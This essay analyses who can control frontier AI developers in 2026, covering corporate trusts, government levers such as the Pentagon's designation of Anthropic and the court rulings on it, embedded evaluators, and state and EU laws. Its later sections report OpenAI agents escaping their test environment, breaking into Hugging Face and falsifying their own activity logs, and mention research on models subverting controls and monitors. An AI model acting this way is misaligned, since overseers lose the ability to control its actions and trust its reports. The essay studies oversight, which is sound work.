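Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust. They call this power a kill switch, and think it would restrain the trustees even if investors never used it. It would also make the trustees less able to protect the public when doing so was expensive. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by lawyers who helped design the trust, says the required majority would rise over time, as the technology became more powerful and the company's commitment mattered more.

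The details were unclear even before the listing. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentator's reading of the earlier charter, quotes thresholds of 75% of certain investors' votes, alongside other conditions, or 85% of all votes excluding the trust's. The commentator doubted that these matched Anthropic's public description and suggested that the real override might be in a separate agreement. The commentator also read the charter itself as letting the trust keep its special share for as long as it wanted.

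It is also unclear whether the investor override still exists after the listing. The accounts of the prospectus in The Straits Times, Financial Express and International Business Times describe the trust's right to elect directors but mention no way for investors to end it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that, according to the prospectus, the founders' and the trust's votes don't depend on their economic stakes and will not be diluted. That makes an investor override seem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

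Even if the override survived, investors may no longer be able to use it by themselves. If it counts all general votes, outside investors have only about 39% and could not reach either 75% or 85% without the founders. The founders have about 61% and would need just over a third of the outside votes to reach 75%, or about three-fifths to reach 85%, so they could threaten to remove the trust with investors' help. Investors could decide alone only if the rule excluded the founders' special share from the count.

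## When a government decides who may train or use a model

A government can overrule founders, trustees and investors without owning any shares. It can order a company to stop, or just warn its executives what might happen if they don't. The table lists seven methods as they work in the United States, where the developers of the leading closed models are based. The times in it are rough estimates.

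| Method | Legal basis | Who can contest it | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | The contract and federal purchasing rules | The supplier, by refusing to sell | Weeks to months |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The company, with limited access to the courts | Days, if officials notify one company directly |
| Security designation | Two supply chain laws, one of them only for defence purchases | The designated company, in federal court | Days |
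| Emergency production powers | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The company, in court, usually after complying | Days |
| Licensing of releases | Would need a new act of Congress | Applicants, through the agency and then the courts | Years to create, then weeks or months per model |
| Ownership stake | A negotiated purchase or an act of Congress | The board and other shareholders | Months |
| Informal pressure | None | Almost nobody, because there is no order to challenge | Hours |

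A government has the least control over a model when it is only a customer. It can ask for a version without certain restrictions, but the developer can refuse, and other customers' versions stay the same. Export controls can affect far more people. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. AI companies employ many researchers from other countries, so a licence requirement could disrupt internal deployment as well as foreign sales.

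Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company fill government orders before anyone else's. For an AI developer, that could mean taking computing power away from other customers. It is much less clear that officials could use the law to make a company retrain a model without its safeguards, because Congress wrote the act with factories and materials in mind.

Some politicians want the government to own stakes in the developers. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay by Adam Thierer, cites reports of preliminary talks between Trump administration officials and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about public stakes or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50% stake in large AI companies. Half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes,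 because the founders' special share carries 50.1%, but a government that can use the other methods may not need votes.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, and had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

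Defence officials argued that once they acquire a technology, they must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor should not decide how the military operates. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders. But "lawful" is a weak limit if, as Davidson thinks, current law might allow military robots that simply follow the president's instructions. The Americans whom the government might monitor also have no say in the contract.

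In February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, he instead announced that the company was a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth's designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved this designation for foreign adversaries.

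On 3 March, Hegseth issued a formal determination under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. The threat to its other business was larger, and its lawyers said a ban would cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

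Anthropic sued in two courts because each law had its own route for a challenge. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August, as Weinger reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her order upheld four of Anthropic's five claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which the First Amendment protects, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond.

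Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to models it supplied for national security systems. Lin found that it had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also thought the government's actions didn't fit its stated fear, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Hegseth had tried to compel Anthropic to supply its technology days before calling the company a danger, and officials were still discussing whether they could use Mythos for sensitive work.

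Lin wrote in her ruling that the department remained free to choose other suppliers, as long as it did so lawfully. The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* reports that the department had kept winding down its use of Claude and planned to finish by 30 September.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law it applied covers supply chain risks from "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, whereas the law in Lin's case covers those from an "adversary" who might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" one. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in this sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said that what mattered was "what Anthropic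 does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two readings of the law are compatible. The judges differed more over the government's motives. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the appeals court attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute alone.

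Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do, and warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that openly enforced a restriction officials disliked. *The National Law Review* goes further and suggests that a supplier might qualify just because it can update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

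Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the department could treat any of these developers as a risk and choose which to exclude. Forethought recommends that military AI refuse to help with a coup. A developer that followed this advice could lose its defence business if officials objected to the refusals.

The ban covers defence work, not the whole federal government, and Lin's ruling was still in effect when ABC News published *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). But a contractor may not know whether the ban applies to an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract. Some contractors may find it simpler to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

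On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties filed a brief in support. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal determination, which suggested to them that he had found the reasons afterwards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also expected the ruling to discourage developers from building safeguards.

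Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

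Anthropic could afford to wait for a ruling. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller company that sold mainly to defence contractors might have accepted the government's terms or gone out of business before any judge ruled.

### From a request to an unpublished framework

The dispute with Anthropic produced written decisions that judges could examine, but the White House's influence over releases has left much less on the public record.

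On 24 June 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request grew out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science offices, so officials were probably more worried about hacking than about politics or competition.

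In July the news channel CNBC reported that the administration was now using a programme called Gold Eagle to decide which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval. The White House answered that participation was "voluntary", but a company can volunteer because it fears the consequences of refusing. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, though what Altman told his staff makes their account more believable.

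The regional water company that wanted early access to Mythos might therefore have to satisfy government officials as well as Anthropic. If the officials turned it down, the company would have no formal decision to appeal.

A company that refuses may face export controls, according to an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Earlier in 2026 the administration imposed them on a leading AI company with, in Cato's view, little or no justification. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the administration would probably do so again to a company that did not "cooperate". Cato doesn't name the company, so we can't tell from the essay whether these controls explain the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

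By October the US government had a framework for evaluating new models but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. An ordinary licensing system has public rules about who needs a licence and how to get one. Conner writes that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Trump had issued an executive order on advanced AI in June, but such an order directs federal agencies and can't by itself require private companies to get a licence.

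The framework hasn't stopped large developers from releasing models often. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The public can't tell whether officials examined those models closely, approved them with little scrutiny or never saw them.

### A legal power to block models

Amodei wants Congress to give the government explicit power to stop dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for compulsory testing for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic published a policy framework at the time, introduced in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that would give the government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

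Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the danger also had to be imminent. Critics objected that the bill would let technology companies dictate how many deaths were acceptable.

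These numbers don't specify how likely the harm must be. A model with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths would cause 100 on average, twice the limit of 50, but an official might still hesitate to call that danger imminent.

Amodei's proposal in his November essay goes further in some respects. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models. They could block both commercial release and internal use if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public from cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to 72news.ru's *Гендиректор Anthropic Амодей предложил внедрить госпроверки ИИ-моделей* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a further power to block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards haven't kept up. Companies would have to assess risks before training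 a model or using it internally, stages at which outsiders now have little chance to object.

Cato's essay appeared before this proposal and criticizes powers the executive already uses. It objects that officials can keep a model off the market without meeting a set standard, publishing their reasons or facing an appeal. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, also intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models a deceptive practice. Cato fears that a president could use such powers to punish a company for its chatbot's politics.

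A good statute would remove much of this discretion. It could limit the grounds to a few physical dangers and require written reasons that a company could challenge in court. Anthropic has twice gotten a court to examine the government's reasons, and won once, so Cato is too pessimistic in saying that companies have no way to do this. But Anthropic had formal designations to challenge, which a company facing a private request lacks.

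Anthropic's case also suggests that a statute may not be enough. The supply chain law defined the risk and required Hegseth to consider milder measures. The appeals court accepted his findings that none was reasonably available and that the matter was urgent. It also accepted that Anthropic could respond after he had acted.

That delay could badly hurt a frontier developer. Lin's temporary order came 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, and her final ruling took six months. With rivals only a few months behind, a company could lose its whole lead while it waited for a judge to lift a mistaken block. Congress could reduce this danger by making an emergency block expire after, say, two weeks unless the agency proved its case at a hearing.

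Thierer's essay for R Street opposes political control of technology more broadly. He argues that if the government owned part of the AI industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and competition would suffer. He mainly opposes state ownership and prefers generally applicable regulation for dealing with AI's risks. His argument therefore counts more strongly against approving customers one at a time than against a safety test that every developer must pass.

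According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made two objections to the November essay. He thinks established companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off.

The first objection depends on the cost of complying. If testing a model cost $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. If the law covered only frontier developers, small companies that build on other firms' models wouldn't have to pay, but a company trying to become a frontier developer would. Public funding for testing would reduce that company's costs but not the delay.

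Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer, because a government could block a model's public release and go on using the model itself. That would give it the exclusive access that Forethought considers one of the main conditions for an AI-enabled coup. To prevent this, a law that lets the government block a model would also have to restrict the government's own use of that model and let a body outside the executive check that the government complied.

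Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei thinks a ban or a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### China's approach

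China's government controls its developers more openly. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require a model's output to uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

A Chinese developer can read these rules in advance, while an American one may not know what the White House framework requires. But the Chinese rules openly include a political test, and a company has little chance of beating the government in court. The rules also exempt AI that a company develops but doesn't offer to the mainland public, so they do less about internal deployment than Amodei's proposal would.

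Chinese authorities can gain influence inside companies with small stakes. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received a seat on its board. This gave the state a say in the subsidiary's decisions with a much smaller stake than the 50% Sanders has in mind.

### When the controlling government is foreign

Suppose a European health ministry uses an American model to sort patients' messages. If the US government tells the developer to stop supplying foreign governments, the ministry can't vote against the officials responsible and would struggle to challenge them in an American court. Its contract may not help, because suppliers usually aren't liable for withholding a service that the law forbids them to provide. Using servers in Europe wouldn't help either, since an American company has to obey American law there too.

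The ministry's best protection is a replacement it has already tested. An open-weight model running on the ministry's own computers would probably be good enough for sorting messages, and no foreign official could switch it off. If a sudden cut-off would cost the ministry $50 million and the replacement would prevent the whole loss, spending $1 million a year on the replacement is worthwhile when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 2%.

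For work that needs a frontier model, the ministry could buy from developers in two countries. This would protect it from a decision by one government but expose it to the politics of both. Building a national model would give the ministry's government more control, but the country would still need advanced chips, and the United States restricts who can buy them. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to tighten those restrictions on China with three bills and to block remote access from China to data centres. The bills aren't aimed at friendly countries, but a friendly country would still rely on the United States to keep treating it as one.

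Governments can also bargain in ways that ordinary customers can't. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. A country in that position could ask for a treaty guaranteeing continued access, or at least several months' notice of a cut-off. A country with nothing comparable to offer could negotiate alongside others, or make sure its replacement works.

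## Who can inspect or stop a training or deployment decision

A health ministry with a tested replacement can cope with a developer's bad decision, but it can't prevent one. Prevention requires someone who notices the problem in time and has the authority to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding test for whether such a person exists. The person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the decision, and must have something to lose by failing to act. Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be reversed, so the person must be able to step in before they are carried out.

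An effective check requires both recognising a danger and having the power to stop it, and some checks provide only one. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised network traffic from the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, but they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They could have stopped the agents at any time during those two months, but they didn't know they needed to. Outside testers often have clear evidence of a danger but no power to do anything except publish it.

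Rosenbacke and colleagues also want evidence that a check works, including the name of the person responsible and a way to stop the decision that somebody has used or tested. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the answer, but anyone can apply the test without those tools. The table gives a rough assessment of the main checks as of the end of November 2026.

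| Check | Detect | Challenge | Stop | Reverse | Who answers for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | Yes | Yes, internally | Yes, if leaders agree | Yes, unless the weights are public | Executives, to their own board |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Depends on staff reports | Yes | Yes, for releases | Unclear | Its members, to the Foundation and two attorneys general |
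| Employees | Often before anyone else | Yes, some with legal protection | Only by refusing together | No | Nobody |
| Testers brought in for one model | Partly | Yes, but may need approval to publish | No | No | Nobody |
| METR inside Anthropic | Yes, with some exclusions | Yes, in public | No | No | METR, through its reputation |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a narrow scope | Yes, with limits on publication | No | No | The assessors, through their reputations |
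| White House Accord | Depends on the auditor | Yes, to a board committee | No new power | No new power | Companies, perhaps to the Federal Trade Commission |
| California and New York AI laws | Mostly from developers' reports | Yes, with fines | No | No | State officials, to voters |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, with fines | Sales in the EU only | Recall from the EU market | The European Commission, to courts and parliament |
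| Lawsuit by a state | Usually after harm | Yes, in court | If a judge orders it | Partly | The attorney general, to voters |

### Rules that a company sets for itself

In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Such frameworks spread after May 2024, when 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed at a summit in Seoul to set risk thresholds in advance. They also promised, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

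Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that pledge. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for removing the pledge, noted by Rosenbacke and colleagues, is that a company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. But people who had relied on the pledge had no say in its removal, and they lost it when rivals were close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to take risks. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run and paused releases even without the pledge. A framework therefore leaves the developer to decide whether to stop.

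Board committees are a stronger check if their members are independent of management. The chair of OpenAI's committee testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's restructuring. No other check in the table has a comparable record of delaying models, although the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

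### Staff who refuse or speak out

Employees often see a problem first, because they run the tests and read the logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues say these employees need something like the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished. They also suggest that a developer should record who challenged a decision and show those names only to an outside supervisor, so that junior staff can object safely.

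California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in effect since January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

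Whistleblower protections let employees detect and challenge a training or deployment decision, but the developer can still replace an employee who refuses to start a training run with one who agrees. SB 53 leaves out most of the workforce and doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside assessors.

According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, three OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack later lost their jobs, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, they will make other employees more hesitant to share information with assessors.

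### Testers who come by invitation

For years, developers have invited outsiders to test models, usually shortly before release. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a programming interface, with access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. This is much more access than a customer gets, but METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report.

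Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a way to count testing that takes such limits into account. If tester $i$ spends $h_i$ hours on a model, the total is

$$\text{CRTH} = \sum_i h_i \, \iota_i \, \alpha_i$$

where $\iota_i$ measures the tester's independence and $\alpha_i$ the tester's access, both on a scale up to 1. Mehta's illustrative access weights are 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for an ordinary programming interface. An independent tester who spends 200 hours on the ordinary interface therefore adds 40 hours to the total. The weights are guesses, and a well-tested model is not necessarily safe, but the formula would make it harder for a developer to present a large amount of shallow testing as thorough.

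In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since kept that promise to very different degrees.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly disagree with those redactions.

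Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. The two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. Accenture therefore has more to lose by offending Anthropic than by missing a problem. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

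On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also introduced procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Each organisation has a limited task:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. It will examine whether models try to subvert the company's controls and whether monitors would notice.
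- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
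- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so a reader would know that something was missing but not what it was.

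Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to its employees, and that none can read its internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they talk substantively. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

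thezvi makes a more basic criticism, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is a serious omission, because a developer's framework is worth little if nobody outside can tell when the developer has ignored it.

Access alone may not be enough for outsiders to inspect a developer well. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

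None of the embedded evaluators can stop training or deployment. Anthropic cites bank supervision as its model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three things that bank supervisors have and these evaluators lack. The bank can't cut off a supervisor's pay, a supervisor's question can become a warning and then an order through well-known steps, and at the last step the supervisor can act, for instance by blocking a dividend or freezing a product. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an outside supervisor block very large training runs, releases above a stated level of capability, and agents working outside a sealed test environment. A contract could grant this power without a new law.

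### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Some reports call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is the title of its text.

The Accord asks each company for four layers of checks, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team verifies that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls. A committee of independent directors receives the reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Because the monitoring applies during training, the Accord covers models before release, which many legal rules do not.

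Each company chooses its own auditor (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*), and the auditor has no power to halt a model. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Cato Institute adds that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies comply, and that no threshold defines when one has failed to.

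The Accord may still have some legal force. Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that publicly made these commitments and then broke them, because that could count as deceiving consumers. The Accord has also had practical effects, since OpenAI cited its commitments under it when announcing its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the Accord requires only an assessment of a company's controls, so OpenAI could satisfy it without giving anyone the employee-like access that Altman had promised 17 days earlier.

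### State laws and the EU AI Act

SB 53 makes some of these promises compulsory. It applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must report on each new frontier model before deploying it. They must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

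Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a developer violates its published framework. But a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore legally drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, even if the pledge was in the framework the law requires.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same companies and information. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended law drops this ban, so neither state can block a release merely because a model is dangerous. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which could help officials who would otherwise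 depend on what developers tell them, but an audit doesn't by itself stop a training run.

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict the model's availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

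The Commission can't use these powers to stop a training run in California, and a developer that withdraws a model from Europe can keep selling it elsewhere. Oversight of internal deployment is also weak. Mehta notes that the Act imposes some duties while a developer is still building a model for the market, but that tools the developer never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime. He proposes that two US federal bodies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the testing centre CAISI, handle reports of AI incidents, but neither can currently require companies to submit them.

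The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the new laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most of its categories of reportable incident involve death or injury, and nobody died in the attack. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which OpenAI's agents arguably did when they falsified their own activity logs. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute at length whether it did.

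On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims long predate frontier AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping their test environment, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

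Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He is also seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. It could count many more if, for example, it treated each misled customer as a separate violation.

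A court order would matter more than the money. If a judge required secure testing and monitoring, OpenAI might have to halt any run that didn't comply. California's general public nuisance law could therefore give the state more power to stop a dangerous practice than its new AI law does. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. By then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times.

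### The case against a stop power

If existing checks rarely include the power to stop a training run or deployment, an obvious remedy is to give that power to an independent supervisor. One danger is that the supervisor would come to serve the companies, because the people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for a developer or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Its regulator let Boeing check much of the aircraft itself before two crashes killed 346 people. They propose paying supervisors from a pool funded by all the companies, giving them fixed terms and making them wait before taking a job with a developer. These rules would reduce a supervisor's dependence on the companies but not remove it.

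A supervisor may also be too timid. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. One proposal is to require a record and a review of a supervisor's decisions not to act. Politicians could also use the power to punish a company they dislike, as Judge Lin found when she ruled on Anthropic's first supply chain designation. An independent body would be harder to misuse than a cabinet secretary, but only if the government couldn't easily replace its members.

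The most common objection to stopping a developer is the delay. Suppose a two-week stop costs the developer $500 million and would prevent a $50 billion disaster if something were wrong with the model. The stop is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. A six-month stop at the same weekly cost would come to $6.5 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 13%. A supervisor can therefore justify a short stop on quite weak evidence, but needs much better evidence for a long one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose roughly this, with a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend and a fast right of appeal.

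A developer loses more by stopping if its rivals keep going, so the paper proposes that the binding stops take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up. This would protect the first company to agree, but it would also let the least cautious companies delay the whole arrangement by refusing to sign. The paper therefore argues that lasting supervision will need legislation.

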